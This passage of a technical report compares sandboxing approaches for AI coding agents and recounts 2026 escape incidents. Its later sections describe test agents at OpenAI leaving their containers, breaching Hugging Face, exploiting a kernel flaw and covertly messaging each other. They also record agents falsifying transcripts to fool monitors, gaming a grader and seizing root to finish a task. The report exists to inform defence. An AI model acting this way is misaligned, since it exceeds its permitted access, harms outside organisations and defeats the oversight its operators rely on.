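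The shims trusted old copies of GRUB with well-known flaws, including BootHole. One GRUB version from Oracle Linux had a feature that could load unsigned code and should never have been in a signed copy. Some shims also had a bug in their check for revoked certificates. A signed program records the length of its signature in two places, and these shims used one value to verify the signature and the other to check for revocation. If the values differed, a shim could accept a program whose certificate was on the forbidden list. Shim's developers had fixed this bug about ten years earlier, but nobody had revoked the old shims.

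The flaws affected any machine that trusted Microsoft's 2011 third-party certificate, whatever operating system it ran. Microsoft revoked the 11 shims on 9 June 2026, nearly four months after ESET's report. CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) warns that such revocations may stop a machine from starting if it receives the new forbidden list before its updated boot software and certificates.

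Revoking these shims doesn't solve the whole problem. The public review process for shims began in 2017, and ESET says nobody can reliably count the ones Microsoft signed before then. Other signed programs have also been vulnerable. In a case from January 2025, ESET found that several recovery tools would run unsigned code because they loaded programs with their own code instead of the firmware's standard functions. Nine days after the shim disclosure, CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) reported more vulnerable boot programs.

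CERT/CC says that exploiting these failures requires administrator rights or some other way to change the start-up process, and a sandboxed command has neither. The failures still matter because they let an attacker who has already escaped the sandbox survive a restart and, in some cases, a reinstallation of the operating system.

Measured boot can still help when secure boot fails in this way. An old shim has a valid signature, but its hash differs from the usual shim's, and the firmware records that hash before the shim runs. The Hacker News' *New UEFI Secure Boot Vulnerability* (2025) lists remote attestation among the defences against the recovery-tool flaw.

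### The 2026 certificate expiry

Microsoft's original secure-boot certificates date from 2011 and reach their expiry dates in 2026. Microsoft has been replacing them with certificates issued in 2023.

| 2011 certificate | Expiry date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | signs changes to the accepted and forbidden lists |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | signs third-party boot software, including shim |
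| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | signs the Windows boot loader |

The June expiry did not lock out the old shims, because the firmware ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a signature. ESET points out that everything signed with the old certificate stays trusted until someone revokes it.

For the same reason, machines without the new certificates keep working. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says they start normally and install ordinary updates, but can no longer receive new revocations or repairs to the Windows boot loader. These machines still accept old boot loaders, and Microsoft can't add any that are later found vulnerable to the machines' forbidden lists.

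Windows Latest reports that most supported PCs qualified for automatic installation in June, but a "meaningful number" still lacked the new certificates when the first old one expired. Microsoft's release notes for the September update, *September 8, 2026—KB5124008 (OS Builds 26200.9445 and 26100.9445)* (2026), still carried a notice about such machines. Owners can still install the certificates, since Microsoft (2026) confirmed in May that the procedure stays the same after expiry. However, some machines need new firmware first, and their manufacturers may no longer support them.

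### What a correct start leaves open

A kernel that started correctly can still be exploited later. The registers hold measurements of what the machine loaded, so an attestation made after the exploit can look exactly like one made before it. Abdollahi and colleagues state that Airlock's reports do not prove that the measured software remains uncompromised.

Verified disks have the same weakness, because the kernel checks a block only when reading it from the disk. Copy Fail alters the cached copy after that check. Restarting the machine discards the altered copy, and if trusted boot has kept the attacker out of the start-up files, the machine returns to a known state. It remains vulnerable until someone installs the patched kernel.

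Trusted boot also doesn't protect files that the user changes every day. A distribution can sign bubblewrap because every user should have the same copy, but it can't sign a developer's project settings, Git hooks or build scripts in advance. The developer could sign each change, but this would give no protection if the agent could use the signing key, and requiring the developer's approval would add another prompt to every edit. The configuration flaws in Claude Code and Cursor would therefore have been exploitable even with a flawless boot chain.

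### A developer's laptop and a cloud server

Usually nobody demands attestation from a personal laptop, and the developer has good reasons to change what boots, such as testing a kernel or installing a driver that the distribution did not sign. Shim allows this by accepting keys that the owner adds, and adding one requires physical access. If the private key stays on the laptop, as it does when Ubuntu signs locally built drivers automatically, an attacker who becomes root can use it to sign a malicious kernel module. Disk encryption tied to the TPM still gives some protection, mainly against someone who steals the laptop or alters its boot loader.

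A cloud operator is in a better position. It can start thousands of servers from one read-only image, so it has only a few sets of expected measurements to maintain. It can withhold passwords and private code until a server passes attestation, and replace any server that fails. Restarting servers from the image between tasks also removes most of what an attacker left behind. But an agent that exploits the kernel just after the server passes attestation can still take any secrets the server has received.

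The attestation evidence for a rented virtual machine often comes from firmware and a TPM that the provider runs as software, so it protects the customer against a tampered image but not against the provider. A company that manages its employees' laptops can adopt part of the cloud approach by requiring attestation before a laptop can reach private repositories. The company then has to keep its list of expected values current for many laptop models and firmware versions, and each mistake in the list locks a developer out of work.

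## How stronger isolation has held up

Trusted boot does not stop sandboxed code from exploiting the kernel later. gVisor and microVMs address this by running the agent on a second kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still needs a route to the host. The page-cache flaws of spring 2026 did not give attackers one. Two later attacks did reach the host. SharedRoot, in July, succeeded because the virtual machine shared too much of the host's disk, and PwnEscape, in October, exploited a flaw in the host's own kernel.

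### Which kernel did the decryption

Google offers gVisor as GKE Sandbox, an option in its managed Kubernetes service. In May 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported that clusters of Ubuntu machines were vulnerable to the Fragnesia flaw but clusters using GKE Sandbox were not. Clusters on Google's Container-Optimized OS were also unaffected, so gVisor's second kernel was not the only way to avoid the flaw.

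Im lists gVisor, Kata Containers and AWS's Fargate service as effective defences against Copy Fail. Kata Containers puts each group of containers in a virtual machine, and Fargate does the same with microVMs. E2B, which runs each customer's sandbox in its own Firecracker microVM, said that Copy Fail did not affect it. Declaw, another sandbox vendor, tested a Firecracker microVM by running an exploit for the third flaw inside it. *Dirty Frag*, a summary of the test, reports that the exploit changed only the microVM's own cached files, even though code in the microVM started with more privileges than code in the comparison container.

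E2B and Declaw profit from this result, but you can check their explanation without trusting them. In a container, the host's kernel does the faulty decryption, so the altered page belongs to the host. In a microVM, the guest's kernel (the one inside the virtual machine) does the faulty decryption, so the altered page is in the memory the host has set aside for that virtual machine. The processor keeps the guest out of the rest. In gVisor, the request goes to gVisor's own code instead of the faulty Linux routine.

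The guest's kernel still needs the patch. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) lists Fargate among the affected services, with updates due between 15 and 25 May. This need not contradict Im, because a flaw in the guest's kernel can let an attacker take over one customer's microVM, including any code and passwords in it, without reaching the host or other customers.

The host needs patches too. After an earlier kernel flaw in 2020, Google Cloud said in *gVisor* that GKE Sandbox users' own containers were safe but that they should still upgrade, because every machine also runs system containers outside gVisor.

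The programs that set up a sandbox can also have flaws. A later Google Cloud bulletin describes several in containerd, which prepares containers before they start. One let an attacker read files on the host through the command for viewing a container's log. The flaws affected all GKE configurations, and according to the bulletin, containerd does some of this preparation on the host before it starts gVisor.

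Firecracker has also had flaws. Its companion program, the jailer, confines the Firecracker process on the host as a second line of defence. In January, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reported that the jailer could overwrite files on the host. Anthropic later reported a flaw in an optional method of connecting virtual devices, but AWS (2026) says the default method is not affected.

### SharedRoot and the folder behind the guest kernel

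Claude Cowork can run locally on a Mac inside a Linux virtual machine. Each session gets its own user account without administrator rights and a seccomp filter, and the user chooses which folders to connect. The Hacker News reports that the security firm Accomplish AI connected one folder to a new session and sent one short message. The agent then read and wrote files across the Mac without triggering a permission prompt.

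The cause was the way Cowork shared folders. A background service mounted the Mac's entire file system in the virtual machine, with write access, at a location that only the guest's root account could see. The agent ran as an ordinary user, and the guest's kernel kept it from opening that location. Any flaw that made the agent root inside the virtual machine therefore also gave it access to the Mac's files.

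Accomplish used a flaw called pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331) in kernel code that edits network packets. Using that code normally requires administrator rights over the network, but Cowork's virtual machine let ordinary users create namespaces, and a user who creates one has those rights inside it. On the Mac, the agent then had the logged-in user's rights, including access to SSH keys and cloud credentials.

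The agent reached the host through a shared folder that Cowork had set up deliberately, without needing a flaw in Apple's virtualization software. The virtual machine provided a second kernel, but Cowork relied on that kernel alone to protect most of the Mac's files.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a fix. By default, the latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud, where the agent's virtual machine has no Mac file system to mount. Users who run it locally are still exposed. The Hacker News says at one point that the flaw was patched, but the rest of its account contradicts this. Accomplish estimates that about 500,000 people were running local sessions.

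The move to the cloud protects people who accept the default. It gives less protection to people who run Cowork locally to keep private files off other companies' servers, because SharedRoot exposes those files.

Accomplish recommends tightening the seccomp filter, preventing the guest kernel from loading modules automatically, and stopping ordinary users in the virtual machine from creating namespaces. These steps would make the kernel harder to exploit. But Oren Yomtov, who led the research, argues that flaws like pedit COW appear so regularly that a defender is always "structurally one bug behind".

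His more useful recommendation is to share only the folders that the user connected, because an attacker with root in the virtual machine would then gain little access to the Mac. Accomplish's fallback is to mount the whole file system read-only, which would stop the agent from planting files on the Mac but still let it read the SSH key.

### PwnEscape and the host's network code

A microVM has no network card of its own, so its packets usually pass through the host's kernel. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found a vulnerability there, CVE-2026-99999, which he named PwnEscape. He found it during a bug-hunting challenge run by the cloud company Vercel, which paid him $50,000.

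The flaw involves checksums, the numbers computers use to detect damaged packets. To save work, a virtual machine can leave a packet's checksum blank and specify where the host should write it. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains that the host's kernel checked the packet's header, then wrote the checksum without making sure that the location was outside the header. A hostile virtual machine could therefore make the kernel overwrite the header's length after checking it. The kernel then treated a 20-byte header as a 60-byte one and copied 32 bytes of neighbouring host memory into packets it sent out.

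Yibelo later turned this leak into control of the host. According to iTnews, his full exploit also wrote to the host's memory and made the Firecracker process run a function of his choice as root. The function only printed a message to prove it had run, and the virtual machine kept working afterwards.

The flaw was outside both Firecracker and KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. In its summary in the spring, Declaw had claimed that an escape from Firecracker would need a bug in one of those two. Declaw left out the rest of the host's kernel, which still handles the guest's network traffic.

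AWS lists Linux versions 4.4 to 6.18 as affected. Anyone who runs KVM virtual machines with the usual virtual network device has to patch the host and restart it, because no change inside the guest can fix the problem. AWS said its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected and that their customers did not need to do anything.

Yibelo demonstrated the escape with Firecracker running as root and without the jailer, which is not how operators are supposed to run it. With the jailer, Firecracker would have had few privileges, and taking over its process would have gained him much less. But the jailer might not have stopped the attack. It relies on namespaces and seccomp filters, which the host's kernel enforces, and Cybernews reports that Yibelo's team also made small controlled changes to that kernel's memory. An attacker who can make the right change there does not need Firecracker's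 privileges. Yibelo has not demonstrated an escape with the jailer in place, so how much it helps is still unknown.

Cybernews overstates the flaw in saying it "leaves no security boundary between guests and hosts", given AWS's statement and the missing jailer. It reports no confirmed use by attackers. The Linux kernel's CVE team scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assume an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. Agents can often meet this condition easily, since Docker's microVM product gives the agent root by design.

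Kernel developers accepted the fix on 8 October and merged it into the main source on 14 October. It discards packets whose checksum would overwrite the header. Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox have released patched kernels, and Red Hat has done so for some products. SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs at the end of the month.

Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reasoning involved in finding the flaw. pwn.ai puts the cost of the model at under $700, which excludes the researchers' time and any failed projects. A security specialist at Perplexity AI says he found the same bug with an AI assistant in less than two hours, after seeing a screenshot of the bounty. Hardly anyone had publicly demonstrated an escape from KVM before, but defenders can no longer count on such work being slow and expensive.

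### SideKernel

SideKernel and Cowork's local mode both use Apple's virtualization software to run Linux on a Mac, and both share host folders with it. But Prasakis designed SideKernel on the assumption that a hostile agent already has full privileges inside the virtual machine. SideKernel shares only the folder in which the developer starts it, and the developer must approve any request for another file on the Mac. Claude's login details also stay outside the virtual machine, in a small host program that adds them to the agent's requests. A flaw like pedit COW would therefore gain an attacker almost nothing in SideKernel.

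Prasakis designed SideKernel mainly to be convenient. Of the 33 people in his survey who were using or had used a sandbox for their agents, eight had trouble with network connections, eight disliked having to set up their tools again, and seven found sharing files slow or difficult. Among those who had never used a sandbox, about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

Prasakis turned these complaints into 23 tests, each checking whether a sandbox has a built-in feature for a particular task. SideKernel and Docker's product each passed 19, and three open-source microVM sandboxes passed 12 each. He wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and he presents the scores as a rough signal. The tests don't measure speed or resistance to attack, so they show only that a microVM can be nearly as convenient as working directly on the Mac.

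Some of these conveniences add risk. SideKernel automatically makes any network port the agent opens available on the Mac, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to offer harmful services to the host. A developer can also save the state of the virtual machine for later sessions, which would preserve anything the agent had tampered with. The host programs that handle files, ports and logins accept requests from a guest that may be hostile, and PwnEscape shows the harm one mistake in such code can do.

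### Airlock

Abdollahi and colleagues go further than Prasakis by not trusting the host either. In Airlock, the agent's virtual machine has no network card or disk of its own. It can only send requests to the supervisor's virtual machine, which carries out the permitted ones. The agent sees fake passwords, and the supervisor's machine replaces them with real ones in requests to approved services.

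SharedRoot would not work against this design, because the second machine checks every file request, and having root access in the workload does not change the second machine's rules. PwnEscape would also fail in its published form. The second machine opens network connections itself, so the agent never hands raw packets to a trusted kernel. But the two machines exchange data through shared memory, and some of the code that reads this data is in the second machine's Linux kernel. A bug in that code could have the same effect as PwnEscape.

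Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock before any processor with the Arm features it needs was on sale, so they measured its speed on a small development board that imitates those features in software. They had an agent do 12 tasks six times each, and compared Airlock with a system that put the agent and its supervisor in the same protected virtual machine.

| Measurement (means for tasks, medians for messages) | One virtual machine | Airlock | Change |
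|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Local work within a task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Whole task, with the outside audit record | 85.7 s | 95.0 s | +11% |
| Round trip of a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs | −12% |
| Round trip of a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs | +118% |

Large transfers between the two machines slowed the most, by 51% to 70% relative to the comparison system. Most file operations were at most 14% slower, but saving each small change to disk immediately took two and a half times as long, which could matter for an agent that works with a database. These slowdowns add little to the total running time because the agent spends most of it waiting for the language model.

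The audit record delays each new encrypted connection by about a quarter of a second, because Airlock waits for the outside ledger to store the record first.

The 7% is the overhead of splitting one protected virtual machine into two, and a developer who moves an agent out of an ordinary process sandbox would face other overhead too. The figure is also rough because the agent did not take the same steps each time. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

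### The case for precise rules

AWS's *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), on flaws in the container program runc, states that the company "does not consider containers a security boundary" and does not use them to separate customers. Im likewise advises operators to put customers who need strong isolation from one another in virtual machines or gVisor. The same reasoning applies to process sandboxes like bubblewrap and Sandlock, which also share the host's kernel.

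Wang and Zheng agree about hostile customers on a shared server, but they consider a developer's workstation a different problem. The dangers they expect there, such as mistaken deletions and injected instructions, can occur without a kernel flaw. If an agent has permission to send data to a server, running it under a second kernel will not stop the transfer. The credentials stolen in Anthropic's internal exercise would have left a microVM just as easily, unless a network rule had blocked the connection.

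The Sandlock paper argues that agents need more precise rules than most sandboxes offer. Allowing a network address isn't precise enough, because an attacker's service may share an address with one that the agent legitimately uses. Sandlock can also limit which pages a program requests and whether it may send data to them. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the program accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic. The rules can tighten during a task, for example by allowing network access while the agent installs packages and withdrawing it before the tests run.

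Their other argument is speed. On a laptop processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a simple command, and the command finished about 44 times faster than in Docker. They also ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory:

| Redis test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | about 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
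| Time within which 99% of requests finish | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | roughly three times as long |

The differences between Sandlock and no sandbox are within normal variation between runs. But these results only cover rules that the kernel enforces on its own. The more precise network rules send each message through Sandlock's supervisor, which raised the round-trip time for a small message from 20 to 55 microseconds. This is still negligible compared with a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

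Wang and Zheng also did not run Redis in gVisor or a microVM, the main alternative, so their results don't show how much a second kernel reduces speed. Start-up time matters less if the agent keeps one virtual machine for a whole session, as it does in SideKernel. Starting a microVM once would hardly be noticeable at the 100 milliseconds Wang and Zheng give. But all commands in the session then share one set of permissions unless something inside the virtual machine separates them, whereas Sandlock can give each command its own.

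gVisor's costs have also fallen. gVisor's developers report that they can restore a saved 2-gigabyte sandbox in 71 milliseconds if the file is already in memory, or 939 milliseconds from disk. Wang and Zheng object that gVisor causes compatibility problems with build tools. Engineers at the Chinese company Tencent, writing on gVisor's blog, put a number on this after more than 74,000 side-by-side runs with and without gVisor. Compatibility problems affected about 1.7% of their test cases, and they say they have resolved them. Tencent now runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. A developer with unusual tools might still run into problems that Tencent's tests did not include.

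### Which threats each approach stops

The table compares a process sandbox that has precise rules with a microVM that has no rules beyond its choice of shared folders.

| Threat | Precise rules on the host's kernel | MicroVM without further rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the home folder by mistake | stopped | stopped, if the home folder is not shared |
| Injected instructions send private code to an unknown server | stopped | not stopped |
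| Injected instructions send it through a permitted service | stopped only if the rules cover individual requests | not stopped |
| Agent plants a project file that a host program later runs | stopped only if a rule protects that file | not stopped if the real project folder is shared |
| Kernel flaw such as Copy Fail | attacker can reach the host | attacker gets the virtual machine and whatever it shares |
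| Flaw in host code that serves virtual machines, such as PwnEscape | no virtual machine to attack from | attacker can reach the host |
| Timing side channel | not stopped | not stopped, as VMScape showed |

Neither column's protections are enough for an agent that reads untrusted web pages and also runs unknown packages. Wang and Zheng are right that most everyday failures belong in the table's first three rows, where a second kernel adds little beyond what rules can provide. But their position depends on kernel exploits staying rare on developers' machines, which is doubtful while distributions take weeks to ship fixes for flaws with published exploits.

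A developer can combine both approaches. Docker's product pairs a microVM with a list of permitted websites, and Airlock applies Landlock rules inside the workload and its own rules outside it. The protection then depends heavily on where the rules are enforced. Cowork's virtual machine had a seccomp filter and restricted user accounts, but the guest's kernel enforced both, and they stopped protecting the Mac once the agent had exploited that kernel. If Cowork had shared only the connected folders, the host would have enforced that limit, and the agent could not have removed it by becoming root in the guest.

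## What has been observed in real incidents

SharedRoot and PwnEscape are demonstrations by researchers. Real attacks are harder to study because the attackers and victims, who know most about them, often have reasons to keep quiet. Even so, the public record of 2026 shows human attackers using at least one of the kernel flaws described above, and AI agents leaving a test environment without anyone telling them to.

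### Human attackers and kernel flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CISA added Copy Fail, citing evidence of active exploitation. According to a copy of the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), CISA added the flaw on 1 May, two days after Theori disclosed it. The entry set a repair deadline of 15 May and listed the flaw's use in ransomware attacks as "unknown".

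On the same day, Microsoft (2026) described exploitation as limited and said it had mostly seen people testing the published exploit. NHS England judged further attacks highly likely in *Active Exploitation of Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*. The listing shows that attackers used Copy Fail, but not how often, or whether any of the attacks started inside a sandbox.

Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* counts just over 20 Linux kernel entries in the catalogue as of 30 April, including Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe. The kernel has thousands of CVE entries. Most of the difference is probably due to how freely the kernel project assigns CVEs, but some may be due to undetected attacks.

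The evidence that attackers have used Dirty Frag is weaker. In a post of 8 May, updated on 14 May, Microsoft (2026) reported limited attacks that "may be indicative" of either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. An attacker logged in to a server over the network, ran a program and immediately gained higher privileges through su. The attacker then changed a file that controls logins to GLPI, a program for managing a company's computers, and read and deleted records of users' sessions. Exploits for both flaws can work through su, so its use doesn't establish which flaw was involved. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*, kept by the university's security staff, marks Copy Fail as exploited but Dirty Frag and Fragnesia as not. Microsoft had seen no attacks with Fragnesia by 14 May.

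In the attack that Microsoft describes, the attacker needed an account on the server before exploiting the kernel flaw. A coding agent that runs a malicious package completes that first step for the attacker. The attacker changed the login file only after gaining higher privileges, so this is not an example of using a tampered configuration file to get past a sandbox.

### Side channels and configuration files

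Cloudflare reported no sign of Spectre attacks on Workers in three years, and Intel made a similar statement about its own processors. Neither statement shows how often attackers have tried side channels elsewhere.

The evidence on attacks through coding agents' settings files and hooks comes from tests by Cymulate and Pillar. The attacks worked in shipped products, but the tests don't show whether criminals have used them.

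Such an attack would be hard to recognise afterwards. Neither the agent's change to the file nor the command that followed would look unusual in a log, and the file might not appear in the project's history if Git doesn't track it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym with some of its usual safeguards off to measure what the models could do. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal research model trained to be very persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

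The agents worked in containers without direct internet access. They could contact Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages and could reach machines that the containers could not. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used it to send requests to the internet. They then collected Hugging Face passwords and access tokens that users had accidentally made public, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

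Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained root access to at least one of the machines hosting Hugging Face's containers. OpenAI attributes that step to access rights in the software that manages the containers, and mentions no kernel flaw. The step resembles the easier tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, where a container has an access right that lets it reach the host.

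Earlier, on 9 July, two agents separately became root in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox, and OpenAI does not say how. They may have used a kernel flaw, a configuration mistake or something else. OpenAI's network controls still blocked the second agent when it tried to reach the internet, so it had to go through Artifactory, a flawed service that the sandbox was allowed to contact.

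This differs from most of the flaws in earlier sections because the restriction on the containers' network access worked as OpenAI had configured it. Its designers had allowed one connection and relied on the service at the other end to refuse improper requests. The closest parallel is the flaw that let coding agents send work to Docker's background service, which had more rights than the agents.

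METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages through Artifactory, and about 700 joined the attack. These were a small minority of the agents, but the failure to isolate them mattered a great deal, because one agent's discovery became available to all the others on the message board.

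Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Explanations of the agents' behavior differ, but none depends on an intent to do harm. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said according to Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

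Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June, staff found the agents' message board after a security alert but decided that the test could continue. After the agents took over and overloaded Artifactory, OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the flaws it knew about. The rebuilt version came online on 6 July, and agents were using it to reach the internet again within two days.

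Afterwards, OpenAI moved these research workloads into microVMs, initially blocked all their outgoing connections, and removed Artifactory from that environment. Removing Artifactory closed the route to Hugging Face, which microVMs alone would have left open because the agents could still have contacted Artifactory from inside them.

The incident is weaker evidence of how often a coding agent on a developer's laptop would behave this way, because these agents had instructions to attack software, very large budgets and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that it uses in Codex. However, OpenAI sells Codex, and the result concerns the model's behaviour, while a sandbox is supposed to make safety depend less on that behaviour.

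### A kernel flaw on OpenAI's own machines

On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI's agents found that a machine running Artifactory had a published flaw in its kernel's networking code, CVE-2026-53362. They fetched a public exploit, adapted it, and used it to escape one of Artifactory's containers and gain root access to the host machine. From there they spread to connected systems. OpenAI says this did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach.

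This is direct evidence that AI agents can escape a container through a kernel flaw that nobody planted, without being asked to. However, the flaw was already known and the machine was unpatched. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* dates the first proof of concept to 4 July, 15 days before the agents used the flaw. The timing is consistent with the KEX-bench results, in which models did much better once they had a proof of concept to work from.

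CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its report, according to Gridinsoft's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape*. Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) links the listing to the reports about OpenAI's agents and concludes that such exploitation is "repeatable", but one company's incident cannot establish that. The incident does mean that a catalogue entry is no longer necessarily a sign of human attackers.

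The agents also altered files that other programs relied on. Starting on 9 July, they replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's store with one of their own to try to get OpenAI's test system to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. Pillar's researchers had used the same approach against coding agents.

In an earlier training run, an agent had to give a social-media post a particular time, but the page offered no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser was running as root, rewrote a system file that controls who has administrator rights, and used its new rights to change the time. The training system then rewarded it for completing the task. The mistake was running the browser as root, so protecting only that file would have left the agent many other ways to do the same thing.

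### Anthropic's evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI's agents had to find new flaws in a service before they could reach the internet. Anthropic's incidents arose from mistakes in how the tests were set up, so they are not evidence of a kernel or side-channel escape. In both cases, however, a model told to attack practice targets could reach real ones, so the consequence for the outside organisations was similar.

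### Observed use of each route

| Route | Human attackers | AI agents acting on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel flaw | Copy Fail confirmed; Dirty Frag possible | CVE-2026-53362, on a machine at OpenAI |
| Side channel | no sign on Cloudflare Workers in three years | none described in OpenAI's report |
| File that a trusted program later uses | shown to work on coding agents by researchers; criminal use not established | container image replaced at OpenAI, apparently never run |
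| Start-up process | BlackLotus malware on Windows | none described in OpenAI's report |
| Permitted service with more access than the sandbox | shown to work through Docker by researchers; criminal use not established | Hugging Face breach |
| Mistake in setting up the environment | not covered by these incidents | Anthropic's evaluations |

Each cell in the last column is based on one company's tests, so the table shows which routes agents have used at least once but does not rank them by how common they are.

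### Why the record is uneven

The absence of reported side-channel attacks is weak evidence that none took place, because such attacks may be hard to detect. If 50 independent attacks each have a one-in-five chance of detection, somebody will almost certainly notice at least one, but if the chance is one in a hundred, all 50 will go unnoticed about 61% of the time. Nobody knows the true chance for side channels, but L1TF Reloaded describes months of experiments on two large clouds that didn't set off an alarm.

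Side-channel attacks can leave traces. Schwarzl and Pedersen report that their attack's timing traffic had distinctive patterns, and Cloudflare is investigating whether its detector could use them. But a company that doesn't yet know what to look for may not keep the data that would reveal an attack.

Page-cache attacks are easier to detect, but evidence of them can disappear too. Microsoft warns that altered files may stay in memory after an administrator disables the faulty kernel module. It recommends checking important files and considering whether to clear the cache, though clearing it may destroy the best evidence of what the attacker did. One of Microsoft's listed alerts covers suspicious launches of programs like su, but an attacker who altered a shared library instead might not trigger it.

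Attackers also tend to use the easiest route that works. OpenAI's agents used passwords that people had left in public and an exploit that someone else had written, so they did not need to spend hours on a cache-timing attack. A route can be missing from the record because it is impractical or because attackers had an easier one. In the second case, attackers may turn to it once defenders close the easier route.

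Companies decide much of what becomes public about these incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. The agents' activity inside OpenAI had no outside victim to report it, so the public knows about the kernel exploit only because OpenAI chose to describe it. METR's investigation did not cover that part of the incident or check the claims in OpenAI's report.

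OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation. Its investigators admit that, when making judgement calls in drafting, they considered the risk that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions and say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

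Even the raw logs may not be reliable evidence. METR found that agents had learned to make one command look like another in their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications of this kind. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors finally see. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI's monitors use records that the agents could not reach. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so METR had to use AI systems for much of the reading, though it says these systems are often unreliable.

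METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, the investigations would examine which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation.
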